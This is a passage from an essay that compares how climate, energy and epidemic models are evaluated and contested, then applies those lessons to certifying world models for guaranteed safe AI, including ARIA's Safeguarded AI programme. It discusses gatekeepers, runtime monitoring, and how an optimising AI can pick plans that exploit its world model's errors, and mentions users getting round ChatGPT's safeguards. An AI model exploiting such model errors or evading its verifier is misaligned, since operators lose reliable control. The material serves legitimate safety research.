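Emulators provided a warming estimate for each of the 1,202 scenarios, which were then sorted into categories. In 541 of them, or 45%, the world has a better than two-thirds chance of staying below 2 °C. In 29, or 2.4%, warming is more likely than not to exceed 4 °C. These percentages don't measure how likely either outcome is. Many scenarios stay below 2 °C because researchers, and the governments that fund them, wanted to know how to reach that goal. A team that runs the same pathway with twenty different carbon prices adds twenty scenarios without making the outcome any more likely.

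A few model families, including REMIND from Potsdam and MESSAGE from IIASA, also supplied a large share of the collection. In an invented example, one family submits 90 scenarios that remove an average of 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2050, and another submits 10 that remove 3 billion. The average across scenarios is 9.3 billion tonnes, but weighting the two families equally gives 6.5 billion. A minister who reads that "most scenarios" rely on large-scale carbon removal may mainly be seeing the first family's results.

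Giving each model family equal weight does not remove the assumptions the families share. Many of the models are designed to find the cheapest way to reach a climate target, so their scenarios often include large emissions cuts in poorer countries, where cuts cost less, regardless of what people there might think is fair. The IPCC's summary notes that most of the scenarios make no explicit assumptions about global equity.

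Comparing energy scenarios with what later happened will not settle which models are best. If a scenario assumes a carbon tax that no government introduces, its failure to come true is not evidence against the model. Hausfather and colleagues could correct old climate projections for the forcing that actually occurred, but an energy modeller would have to rerun an old model with the actual policies, prices and inventions. Some errors are visible without such a rerun. For example, the cost of solar power fell by 85% between 2010 and 2019, much faster than many energy models had projected.

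### Forecasts scored every week

Epidemic forecasters, by contrast, can check their predictions within weeks. In April 2020, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, working with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Every week, teams submitted forecasts of deaths, and later of cases and hospital admissions, for the next four weeks. The organisers combined them and compared the results with the reported numbers.

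Each forecast was a set of ranges with stated probabilities. For one range, the score is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

where l and u are the ends of the range, α is the probability that the outcome falls outside it, and d is how far outside it falls. A low score is better. Suppose 1,200 people die in a week. A team whose 90% range was 900 to 1,300 scores 400. A team that gave 1,000 to 1,100 scores 100 + 20 × 100, or 2,100. Teams therefore gain from narrow ranges only if they are right.

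The organisers evaluated 27 models whose teams had forecast deaths consistently between April 2020 and October 2021. About two thirds beat a naive baseline, which assumed the coming weeks would resemble the last one. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate across states and weeks, although individual models were sometimes more accurate. The organisers first combined the forecasts by taking their mean but soon switched to the median, because a few extreme forecasts could distort the mean. Weighting teams by their past scores helped mainly where the same teams kept performing best.

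The ensemble still missed turning points. It tended to extend the current trend, so it was too low when a wave began and too high after the peak. This was mainly because waves depended on new variants and people's behaviour, which the teams could not foresee. Averaging can make the problem worse. Suppose one team expects 1,000 deaths in week two and 400 in week four, and another expects the reverse. Their average is 700 in both weeks, so the peak that both teams expected disappears. Cases were harder to forecast than deaths, which follow infections by several weeks. The CDC eventually stopped publishing the case forecasts because too many outcomes fell outside the stated ranges.

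A related project, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, asked teams to project what would happen over several months under set assumptions, for instance about vaccination. These projections resemble climate scenarios. The assumptions held for 22 weeks on average before something such as a new variant made them obsolete.

### What modellers can learn without outcomes

The hub's organisers could check whether the ensemble beat a naive forecast, whether its 90% ranges contained 90% of the outcomes and whether the median worked better than the mean. These checks require many outcomes for the same kind of forecast. Climate modellers use perfect-model tests as a substitute, and energy modellers have little that is comparable. Weights fitted to past scores are therefore much easier to defend for forecasting an epidemic next month than for projecting an economy in 2050.

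Other practices can also be used in fields where predictions cannot be checked against outcomes. Organisers can give all models the same inputs, run every combination of climate and impact model, vary one driver at a time, and reject scenarios that do not match present conditions. They can then find the source of a disagreement between models, as the Energy Modeling Forum did with the elasticity of substitution, but they cannot determine from these experiments which model is right.

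Crop scientists can create some future conditions today. In free-air enrichment experiments, they release carbon dioxide over a field and measure the harvest. Several wheat modellers had used such experiments to improve their models, and Asseng and colleagues found that the models disagreed much less about carbon dioxide than about high temperatures. The experiments may not be the only reason, because carbon dioxide also affects fewer processes in the plant. But nobody had tested any of the 27 models against wheat grown with both extra heat and extra carbon dioxide, the combination that farmers will face.

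## Answering critics of the models and of the assessment

Crop scientists can sometimes answer a critic with a field trial. Climate scientists can run fewer such experiments, and the right kind of answer depends on the criticism. Measurements can help settle whether the models warm too fast. If critics object that a stated probability is overconfident, the modellers may have to express less confidence. If they object to secrecy, the modellers need to open their records. Critics have been right on several points.

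### Warming high above the tropics

According to both models and theory, the air about ten kilometres above the tropics should warm faster than the surface. Warmer air near the sea holds more water vapour, and when that air rises, the vapour condenses and releases heat high up. John Christy, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, has long argued that this layer has warmed much less than the models simulate. He and Roy Spencer built the first long temperature record from satellites, which have measured microwaves from the oxygen in the air since late 1978.

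Part of the gap came from the measurements. Early versions of the satellite record showed hardly any warming. In 1998 other researchers found that the satellites had been losing height, which made the air seem to cool. In 2005 another group showed that the Huntsville correction for drift in the time of day of the measurements had the wrong sign in the tropics. Christy and Spencer corrected the errors, and their warming trend rose.

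Another part came from the statistics. In 2007 David Douglass, Christy and colleagues compared 22 models with observations and concluded that they disagreed. They measured the difference against the standard error of the models' average, as if each model were the truth plus an independent error. Suppose the models' trends average 0.22 °C per decade with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the observed trend is 0.10. The standard error is 0.10/√22, or 0.021, so the observed trend is almost six standard errors below the average but only 1.2 standard deviations below it. An extra model drawn from the same distribution would fail this test about two thirds of the time. Benjamin Santer and colleagues also objected in 2008 that the test ignored chance fluctuations in the real climate.

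The criticism has persisted despite better statistics. In 2020 the economist Ross McKitrick and Christy reported that all 38 CMIP6 models they examined warmed faster than observed between 1979 and 2014, both in the tropics and globally. AR6 accepted that the models overestimated warming in the upper tropical atmosphere over those years by at least 0.1 °C per decade.

The cause of the gap between modelled and observed tropical warming is still disputed. Stephen Po-Chedley and colleagues (2021) ran one model many times and found that some runs matched the satellites. In those runs, as in reality, the central and eastern Pacific had warmed little. Of the CMIP6 runs, 13% had a tropical trend within the observed range, and these came from models with both low and high climate sensitivity. The gap therefore does not by itself show that the models are too sensitive to carbon dioxide. These results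 are not a complete defence of the models either, because the other 87% of runs were outside the range and nobody knows whether the Pacific pattern is due to chance. Satellite measurements of sunlight and heat leaving the Earth agree better with the more sensitive models, so the conclusion can depend on which record is cited.

### Probabilities for a 25-kilometre square

In 2009 the UK government published climate projections that gave probabilities, decades ahead, for every 25-kilometre square of the country. The Met Office had run a few hundred versions of one model with different parameter values, used an emulator to estimate the results for values it had not run, and weighted the versions by their fit to observations. It then added a term for the model's structural errors, which it estimated by comparing the model with a dozen others.

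Roman Frigg, Leonard Smith and David Stainforth argued in 2013 that the evidence could not support detailed probabilities of future climate. Because climate models share errors, the differences between them are a poor guide to how far they are from reality. In a nonlinear system, a small error in the form of the equations can also eventually make the whole distribution of outcomes wrong, even if the modeller knows the starting state and the parameters perfectly. A water company may then pay for a design based on a number that is not a reliable probability.

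An invented example shows the effect of shared errors. Suppose the projection for one grid square is 3 °C of warming with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and an engineer designs for 4.3 °C, which warming has a 10% chance of exceeding. If the models share an unrecognised error that also has a standard deviation of 1 °C, the total standard deviation is 1.4 °C and the real chance of exceeding 4.3 °C is 18%.

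The Met Office had described its probabilities as conditional on the method and the evidence, which is a fair reply if users read the conditions. The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin also answered that the mathematics of nonlinear systems does not establish how large the errors in a climate projection are, or how soon they matter. They have a point, since conservation of energy constrains a thirty-year average much more than the weather on one day. But that constraint helps more with projecting global temperature than extreme rain in one grid square in Wales. Frigg and his colleagues seem right about the local detail, and the IPCC makes a similar concession when it calls the range covering 90% of models only "likely". The UK projections of 2018 kept the probabilities but added sets of individual simulations without probabilities.

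### The e-mails of 2009

In November 2009, weeks before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen, somebody published more than a thousand e-mails from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit, which maintains one of the main temperature records. Critics accused the scientists of manipulating data, withholding data from sceptics, and trying to keep unwelcome papers out of journals and IPCC reports.

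The phrase critics quoted most was "hide the decline". It referred to the density of wood in some tree rings, which tracks measured temperatures until about 1960 and then falls while those temperatures rise. For the cover of a 1999 report, the unit's director, Phil Jones, had replaced the later part of the tree-ring curve with thermometer data without marking the join. The decline mattered because tree rings that fail to register recent warmth may also have failed to register warm periods in the Middle Ages.

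A parliamentary committee, a panel of scientists under Lord Oxburgh and a review under Sir Muir Russell investigated the affair in 2010. None found that the scientists had fabricated results. Oxburgh's panel was surprised that they had worked so little with professional statisticians. Russell's team did not question their honesty, but it called the 1999 graph misleading and found a pattern of failing to be open. To test the charge that the unit had kept others from checking its record, the team downloaded station data from public sources and in two days calculated its own trends, which were similar to the unit's.

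The critics were right about access to data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office said the university had mishandled freedom of information requests, although too much time had passed to prosecute anyone. The university had argued that national weather services owned some of the data. After a ruling by the commissioner in 2011, it released records from more than 5,000 stations, withholding only those from a few stations in Poland. The physicist Richard Muller, who had been sceptical of the existing temperature records, led a new analysis using many more stations and found much the same warming. The result convinced him, and it answered critics of the records better than an inquiry could, because anyone could repeat the calculation.

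### Assessments that err towards caution

Other critics think assessments understate the danger. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint and fear accusations of alarmism, so they demand more evidence for a dramatic result than for a mild one. One of their main examples was sea level, which rose by about 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006, while the IPCC's central projection had been below 2 mm a year.

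The record of other projections is more mixed. The IPCC's first report expected warming of about 0.3 °C per decade, which was too high, and the old projections that Hausfather and colleagues tested were too high about as often as they were too low. A general bias towards caution should have produced more underestimates. The argument for such a bias is more convincing for rapid ice loss, which the 2007 report left out of its sea-level range.

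An assessment can overstate one risk and understate another, so those who call it alarmist and those who call it timid can both be right, though not about the same number. Authors can answer both groups by publishing how they reached each range.

### The Department of Energy's report of 2025

In March 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, assembled a Climate Working Group made up of Christy, Spencer, McKitrick, the climate scientist Judith Curry and the physicist Steven Koonin. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of a later lawsuit, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, the group sent a report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in May. The report became public on 29 July. Three days later, EPA formally proposed to repeal its 2009 endangerment finding, the conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and cited the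 report as evidence that the science was too uncertain.

The Department of Energy's *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2025) lists among its main conclusions that warming does less economic damage than people commonly believe and that aggressive emissions cuts could do more harm than good. In a foreword quoted in Curry's *New Climate Assessment Report from US DOE* (2025), Wright explained that he thought media coverage had left many people with an exaggerated view and that he wanted an open debate.

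There is a reasonable case for commissioning such a report. The IPCC chooses its authors from the field it assesses, and a small group of dissenters can put an objection more sharply than a large team that has to agree. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what happens to the replies. In its *Notice of availability* (2025), the Department of Energy called the document a draft, invited comments and wrote that they might help it plan future research, but it did not promise to revise the report. The comment period lasted 30 days and drew 2,833 comments, according to congress.wiki's copy of the docket, *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*.

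Federal rules require peer review for influential scientific assessments. In The Guardian's *Trump team's contentious climate report makes a mockery of science* (2025), the climate scientist Robert Kopp explains that scientists organised their own review when it became clear that the Department of Energy would not. He and Andrew Dessler edited contributions from more than 85 experts, who wrote over 400 pages within a month. Dessler and Kopp (2025) summarise the main arguments in *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*.

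| Subject | Working group's argument | Scientists' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level | No obvious acceleration | The rate rose from about 2.0 mm a year in 1992 to 4.6 mm in 2024, and the group gave no statistical test |
| Heat | The 1930s were exceptionally hot in the US | Natural variability dominates in so small an area, and hot records now outnumber cold ones worldwide |
| Hurricanes | No trend in the number reaching US land | True and expected, but they intensify faster and bring more rain and higher floods |
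| Drought | No trend in rainfall shortages | Dry soils and low rivers have become worse in the western US |
| Models | They warm the US Corn Belt too much | The region covers under 1% of the planet, and errors across the Northern Hemisphere go both ways |
| Crops | Carbon dioxide helps plants grow | Heat and drying will outweigh the benefit |
| Emissions | Widely used scenarios were too high | Scenarios are meant to span a range, and emissions are near the middle |

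The reply is strongest on sea level, where the group had claimed a trend without testing it. It is also strong on the Corn Belt, although the group had a better argument about the upper tropical atmosphere, where most models err in the same direction. The reply's claims about crops go further than the crop model intercomparison supports, since those models project a loss for maize but a gain for wheat, even under very high emissions. Both sides are partly right about emissions, and CMIP has since dropped the highest scenario.

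Dessler and Kopp also counted the report's citations. Nearly 11% were to work by its own authors, compared with an average of 2.4% in the physical science volume of AR6. In two chapters the share was more than a quarter. Such a high share suggests that the group had read the literature narrowly, though it does not make their claims wrong. Dessler and Kopp admit that their own reply, written in a month, must contain errors too.

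Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, answered that scientists had done a lot of "whining and posturing" and offered very little serious criticism. That is hard to reconcile with 400 pages of specific comments. Pielke, in *Science is Not Team Sport*, commended the 85 for their speed but thought that the two documents together showed how not to do an assessment, because each came from one team. This is a fair criticism of the procedure, since the contributors volunteered and each writing team answered for its own section. But it doesn't settle which side was right about sea level, which readers can check for themselves.

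A more formal response came on 17 September 2025. In the National Academies' *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025), a committee examined the evidence gathered since 2009 and concluded that EPA's finding was accurate and that the evidence for it was now stronger. EPA's proposal prompted the study, but the National Academies paid for it themselves, without a commission from any agency.

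### Two review procedures compared

The report and the physical science volume of AR6 differ at nearly every step.

| Feature | Department of Energy, 2025 | IPCC physical science volume, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of authors | The Energy Secretary | An elected bureau, from nominations |
| Size of the team | 5 | 234, including review editors |
| Time from start to release | About 4 months | About 40 months |
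| Review before release | Federal employees, whose names the department withheld | Two rounds open to experts, one for governments only |
| Outside comments | 2,833, after release | 78,007, on drafts |
| Replies to comments | No procedure announced | Published, with the drafts |
| Check on the replies | None announced | Review editors for each chapter |
| Role of governments | One department commissioned and released it | All members approve the summary line by line |

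The American procedure is faster, and a government may need advice within months. The US National Climate Assessment is a closer comparison. Dessler and Kopp note that its latest edition had a 12-week comment period and a review by the National Academies, and that its authors had to publish a response to every substantive comment. The need for speed doesn't explain the missing replies, since the department could have published them later. Without them, an outsider can't tell whether the five authors changed their minds about anything.

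Neither procedure guarantees that the text is right. The IPCC's reviewers spotted the contradiction in the 2007 passage on glaciers, but it stayed in the report. Because their comments were on file, others could later establish how the mistake got through, and the 2010 review could propose remedies.

### The lawsuit and the repeal

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, an outside group that advises the US government must have a balanced membership, hold open meetings and keep public records. On 12 August 2025 the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued, arguing that the working group had met none of these requirements. The government replied that the law did not apply, because the group had only exchanged information. It also dissolved the group and then argued that the case was moot, as the news report *Judge rules Department of Energy's climate working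 group was illegal* describes.

Judge William Young ruled on 17 September that the law did apply. He refused an injunction, partly because the plaintiffs had been able to comment on the report. In January 2026 he ordered the department to name the federal employees who had reviewed the draft. His final judgment, on 30 January, declared that the group had been an advisory committee but did not forbid anyone to use the report. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he was satisfied that releasing the records had remedied the injury, and he dismissed EPA from the case.

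EPA published the repeal 19 days later, on 18 February, and cancelled all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, EPA now argues that it lacks authority over pollutants without direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile. The program does not list the scientific argument from the proposal among the agency's grounds. In *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, Menton (2026), a blogger who supports the repeal, quotes a motion in which the repeal's opponents say that the final rule "purported to eschew reliance" on the working group's report and used a new analysis instead.

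The criticism may have made EPA more careful, but the agency's legal advisers may equally have preferred grounds that do not depend on climate science. No assessment, however good, can settle a dispute about what a statute allows. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program points out that if the courts accept the argument about authority, future administrations could not regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act either.

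Health and environmental groups, a coalition of states and cities, and a group of young people have challenged the repeal in the federal appeals court in Washington. Several again object to the procedure. EPA used modelling it did after the comment period closed to calculate that regulation would be futile, so they asked it to reopen the rule for comment. Briefing on the main questions had not begun by mid-August. On 5 October 2026 the court refused to suspend the repeal while the case continues (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*).

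### Whether openness raised trust

Surveys by researchers at Yale and George Mason universities found that the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in 2008 to 57% in early 2010. Trust in scientists on the subject also fell. Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues attributed part of the fall to the East Anglia e-mails. Trust fell mainly among people with conservative or strongly individualistic views. The economy was also in a deep recession, which draws attention away from such concerns.

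Belief in warming later recovered, but it is hard to attribute the recovery to the inquiries or the released data. Few members of the public read either, and the weather, the economy and party politics all changed over the same years. In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 57% of American adults said they would trust research findings more if the data were public. But their answers to a hypothetical question don't show that anyone's trust rose when East Anglia published its station records.

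Trust in scientists is moderately high worldwide. In a survey of about 72,000 people in 68 countries, published in 2025, it averaged 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. In most of those countries, people trusted climate scientists slightly less than scientists in general.

Experiments are better at isolating how openness about uncertainty affects trust. Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) showed a national sample of Americans different statements about sea-level rise. Readers trusted the scientists more when the statement gave a best and a worst case around the prediction, but not when it also said that the full extent of the damage could not be known. This is awkward for authors who write about ice sheets, where that added caveat is accurate.

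## Which steps could help certify world models for AI verification

A proof that an AI system is safe holds only relative to a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings. Like climate modellers, the people who build such a model will often be unable to test it on situations that matter, because those situations have never occurred. They could use several of the climate modellers' methods, but a model that an AI system plans with can fail in ways that a climate model does not.

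### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for proposals that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the AI system meets the specification, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. The AI system can remain a black box.

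They object that testing alone can find failures but cannot show that none are left. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They would like AI developers to work more like civil engineers. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, fewer than 0.4% did. In *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, co-author Ben Goldhaber gives the example of a guarantee that an AI system helping to run power infrastructure would have a one in a million chance of leaving its agreed limits. He expects such guarantees to cover specific, narrow areas.

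For an AI system that decides every half hour which power stations run and when batteries charge, the specification could require that no line carries more than its rated load and that no customer loses supply. The world model would have to cover lines, power stations, weather, equipment faults and customer behaviour.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if developers managed to build them. The grid examples in the table do not come from their paper.

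| Level | World model | Illustration for a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A controller trained on past operations |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts line loads |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which testers compare with models made by people | An AI system proposes many grid models, and testers check that it gives enough weight to the engineers' own |
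| 3 | One or more causal models with probabilities, "fully audited by human domain experts" | Engineers check every equation and assumption |
| 4 | A model with a proof that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics | A model of lines and transformers derived from electromagnetism |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The controller never sends a command above a fixed limit, whatever the grid does |

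A developer can use different levels for different parts of one system. Level 4 may be possible for power lines but hardly for people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check all of them. This is safe but can be expensive. If a million electric cars can each draw 7 kilowatts, the grid must be able to supply 7 gigawatts in case they all charge at once, even if only one in ten usually does and the normal load is 0.7 gigawatts.

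### The audit

A useful model of a whole grid would therefore probably reach level 3 at best, and its value would depend on the audit. The paper's main text does not explain what the experts should check or what should happen if they disagree.

Dalrymple (2024) asks for the same thing in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). He writes that the models "must be audited by teams of humans" because the proofs treat them as the truth about the outside world. The tools he wants include version control, discussion threads like those used in code review, and red-teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. These tools would help, but the auditors would still need to decide which tests a model must pass and what evidence would make them reject it.

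Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This is plausible, but the accurate model may exist only inside the AI system, in a form no auditor can read. Auditors need a model that is both accurate and readable, and these two aims can conflict.

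Their most ambitious example is an AI system that designs geoengineering measures and verifiably stabilises the climate without harming ecosystems. Its world model would represent the climate under various interventions. A proof based on such a model would be no more certain than the model itself, and after three decades of intercomparison, climate scientists still have only medium confidence in the upper end of their range for climate sensitivity.

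Dalrymple's thesis sets a stricter standard for early applications. The field should have a solid scientific consensus, its phenomena should be measurable in enough detail, and small differences in the starting state should not make predictions unreliable. A power grid meets these conditions much better than the climate does, though he also lists climate prediction among the areas to explore.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

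ARIA backed the programme with £59 million. The original plan was to demonstrate an AI system with quantitative guarantees in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid. A "gatekeeper", built with the help of advanced AI, would allow the system to act only within its verified limits.

ARIA has since changed the plan twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that ARIA had dropped the machine-learning part because AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the capabilities the programme needed would now arrive without its help. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to a toolkit for modelling and verification. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and turned first to cybersecurity.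 Teams from the first round can finish their projects. ARIA reviews new applications quarterly, with one cut-off on 31 October 2026.

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, has taken over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, she writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely in the time available. The programme ends in late 2027. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026) reports Dalrymple's warning, in an interview with The Guardian, that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time.

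Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because the world model is simpler. A firewall is a program, and its code largely determines what it does, so it comes close to the kind of closed system that Oreskes and colleagues thought could be verified. Even so, a proof about a firewall depends on assumptions about the hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips. Success with firewalls will also be little evidence of whether people can audit a model of a grid and its customers. For scientific models, such as climate and epidemic models, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness.

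### How small the error rate has to be

With an error rate ε of 0.001 per step, the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ guarantees about a 37% chance of safety over 1,000 steps, which is only three weeks if each step is half an hour of running the grid. The true chance may be higher, because a wrong prediction does not always cause harm, and if errors cluster in storms, most three-week periods may contain none. But an operator could not accept a system based on a 37% guarantee.

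For a 99% guarantee over the same three weeks, ε must be about 0.00001, or one error in 100,000 half hours. If the auditors compare the model with what happens and see no errors in N independent checks, then as a rule of thumb they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/N. To confirm 0.00001 they need 300,000 half hours without an error, which is about 17 years, and the grid would have changed by then.

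Observation can therefore confirm an error rate of 0.001 within about two months, but this rate is too high to be useful. To justify a lower rate, the auditors also need evidence about how the model is built and how its parts perform, which the methods of climate science might help provide.

### The steps one by one

The last column of the table separates ideas that researchers have proposed for AI from those that are only an inference from climate practice.

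| Step | What it would require of a grid model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Common tests | Every team simulates the same faults and the same recorded days | Proposed for controllers, inferred for world models |
| Disclosed tuning | A log of targets, fitted constants and rejected versions | Version records proposed, the rest inferred |
| Lineage records | A list of the code, data and AI systems behind each model | Shared causes of failure recognised, the list inferred |
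| Held-out data | Comparison with events the developers have not seen | Checks during operation proposed, sealed tests inferred |
| Outlier rules | One model that predicts a failure can block a plan | Proposed for learning agents, rules for removing a model inferred |
| Graded confidence | A separate rating for each assumption behind ε | Explicit uncertainty proposed, ratings inferred |

Common tests are the easiest step to copy. Five teams modelling the same grid, for example, could each simulate a quiet day to see whether the model drifts, the sudden loss of the largest power station, a year of steadily growing solar power, and a recorded day with the real weather imposed. Where the models disagreed, the teams could trace the difference to one component. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes a related project, SAGEflex,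 on AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Its engineers are developing safety specifications, a series of test problems and a platform for comparing solutions. These tests are meant for the AI controllers, so the models behind them would need separate tests.

Shared inputs can hide an error here, as they do in CMIP. If all five teams use the same outdated register of rooftop solar panels, all five models will be wrong in the same direction. Dalrymple lists keeping such network models up to date as a task AI could help with.

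Tuning matters because a grid model also has uncertain constants, such as how quickly power stations respond when a large one fails, or how much demand falls when the frequency of the supply drops. A model can match past disturbances even if its stations respond too slowly and its demand falls too much, because the two errors offset each other, but it will then be wrong if customers behave differently in future. A good disclosure would state which disturbances the developer used for tuning, which constants ended up at the edge of their plausible range, and which versions the developer rejected. Ammann plans a database that keeps abandoned attempts as well as successful ones, which would automate what the Hamburg group did with its notes. An AI agent may abandon thousands of versions, though, so auditors would also need software that picks out the few choices that changed the result.

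### Five models that miss the same hazard

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that redundancy can make a system much safer if its parts fail independently. Suppose five world models each miss a certain kind of hazard 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases a common cause, such as the outdated register of solar panels, makes all five miss the hazard together. Each model still misses 10% in total, so in the remaining 95% of cases it must miss about 5.3%. The probability that all five miss the hazard is

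0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁵ ≈ 5%

This is 5,000 times the figure for independent models, and it stays at 5% with ten models instead of five. Similarly, adding related climate models barely raises the effective number of models.

A record of the code, data and measurements behind each model, and of any AI system that wrote it, would help auditors spot common causes of error. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that shared data and shared internal representations can make components fail together. They also say that evidence from a simulated evaluation depends on whether the evaluator is independent of the system it evaluates. If a developer used the same language model to write the world model and to plan the grid's operation, the evaluation would have little independence, because the world model and the plan might both contain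 the same mistake from the language model's training texts.

Lineage records are not enough to show whether models will fail together, because climate models that share code do not always behave alike and models that don't share code sometimes do. Auditors could test for common failures by planting 200 known hazards in a simulated grid and recording which ones each model misses. If each of five models misses 20 hazards and all five miss the same 10, a common cause accounts for failures on 5% of the hazards, because independent models would almost never all miss the same one. This test covers only hazards that the auditors can think of, so the real share of common failures may be higher.

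### Data that the developers have not seen

Grid operators have an advantage over climate scientists because they can check each day how good yesterday's predictions were. These daily checks reveal less about rare events. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike in England, a wind farm and a gas-fired power station lost output almost at once, and many small generators disconnected. About a million customers lost power. A model could predict ordinary days almost perfectly and still leave out the protection settings that made the small generators disconnect.

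Wang and colleagues therefore do not accept predictive accuracy alone as evidence of safety. A model that learns what it needs for a task may discard details that don't affect the task but determine whether an action is safe. Auditors should score a model on the quantities in the safety specification, such as the load on the most heavily used lines, and should score ordinary days and disturbances separately.

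Keeping data aside is also harder when AI systems write the models. A language model was probably trained on public reports about the power cut of 2019, so if a model it writes reproduces that event, this is weak evidence, just as matching the known warming record is weak evidence for a climate model. A sealed test would need disturbances that happened after the system's training or that the operator never published.

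Dalrymple wants software to keep comparing incoming data with the world model while the AI system operates, especially with the assumptions used in the safety proof. If the data and the model stop matching, a backup controller with stronger guarantees but poorer performance takes over. Climate scientists have no such backup. This approach would help the grid handle slow changes, such as growing demand from electric cars. It would help less with a failure that spreads within seconds, unless the backup can still bring the grid to a safe state.

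### Outliers and confidence

Suppose four of five models predict that a plan is safe and the fifth predicts a blackout. The operator wants to avoid the worst outcome, and the fifth model may be the only one that represents the hazard. The operator therefore has more reason to take an outlying model seriously than a climate scientist who wants a central estimate of warming, who can reasonably give little weight to a model that conflicts with the other evidence.

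Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a method in which the agent keeps the set of world models consistent with the data so far, and adopts a new way of acting only if it improves on the current one under all of them. The guarantee is strong, but the method needs a lot of data and does not yet scale to large problems.

Giving every model a veto also means rejecting more safe plans. If each model wrongly rejects 5% of safe plans and the errors are independent, five models together reject 23%. The operators will then be tempted to remove the model that objects most often. They need a rule set in advance, such as removing a model only after finding the error that causes its prediction. Otherwise, the set could drift towards models that approve the plans, much as climate modelling centres may have discarded models with high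 sensitivity before anyone outside saw them.

The IPCC's separation of likelihood from confidence would also be useful. If a certificate gives only a one in a million chance of failure, readers cannot see that some of its assumptions are much better founded than others. Engineers may have high confidence in the model of the lines, medium confidence in the failure rates of equipment, and low confidence in how customers will respond to new prices. Under the IPCC's rule that a probability needs high confidence behind it, the certificate would give a probability for the lines and equipment only, and would list separately the customer behavior that would invalidate the guarantee. The people who approve the system would then know which assumption to monitor.

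### What does not carry over

The truth can lie outside the range of results from several models. For example, most impact models underestimated the deaths in the 2003 heatwave. A proof that a plan is safe under five models applies to the real grid only if the grid behaves like at least one of them in every way that matters for the plan.

The most important difference is that an AI system searches for the best plan, and the search can lead it to where the model is wrong. Wang and colleagues describe how optimisation favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that finds a rarely used shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has hardly any data from there and has never seen the forklifts that cross it.

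Suppose one in every thousand possible plans for the grid is unsafe, but the world model predicts that it is safe. An operator who picked a plan at random would have a 0.1% chance of choosing an unsafe one. Now suppose an AI system compares 1,000 plans and chooses the cheapest. The unsafe plans may well look cheapest because they use capacity that does not exist. If they always do, the system chooses an unsafe plan whenever its list contains one, which happens in 63% of cases (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The verifier uses the same world model, so it approves the plan.

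Climate projections do not have this problem, because the atmosphere's behaviour does not depend on where a model's clouds are wrong. The problem would arise if an AI system used a climate model to design geoengineering, because the system could choose plans that look good only because of the model's errors. The error rate measured during normal operation therefore understates the error for a system that optimises, and auditors should measure it on the plans the system actually chooses. They could also limit the system to conditions that the data cover. In the warehouse, Delgrange would have the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data about it.

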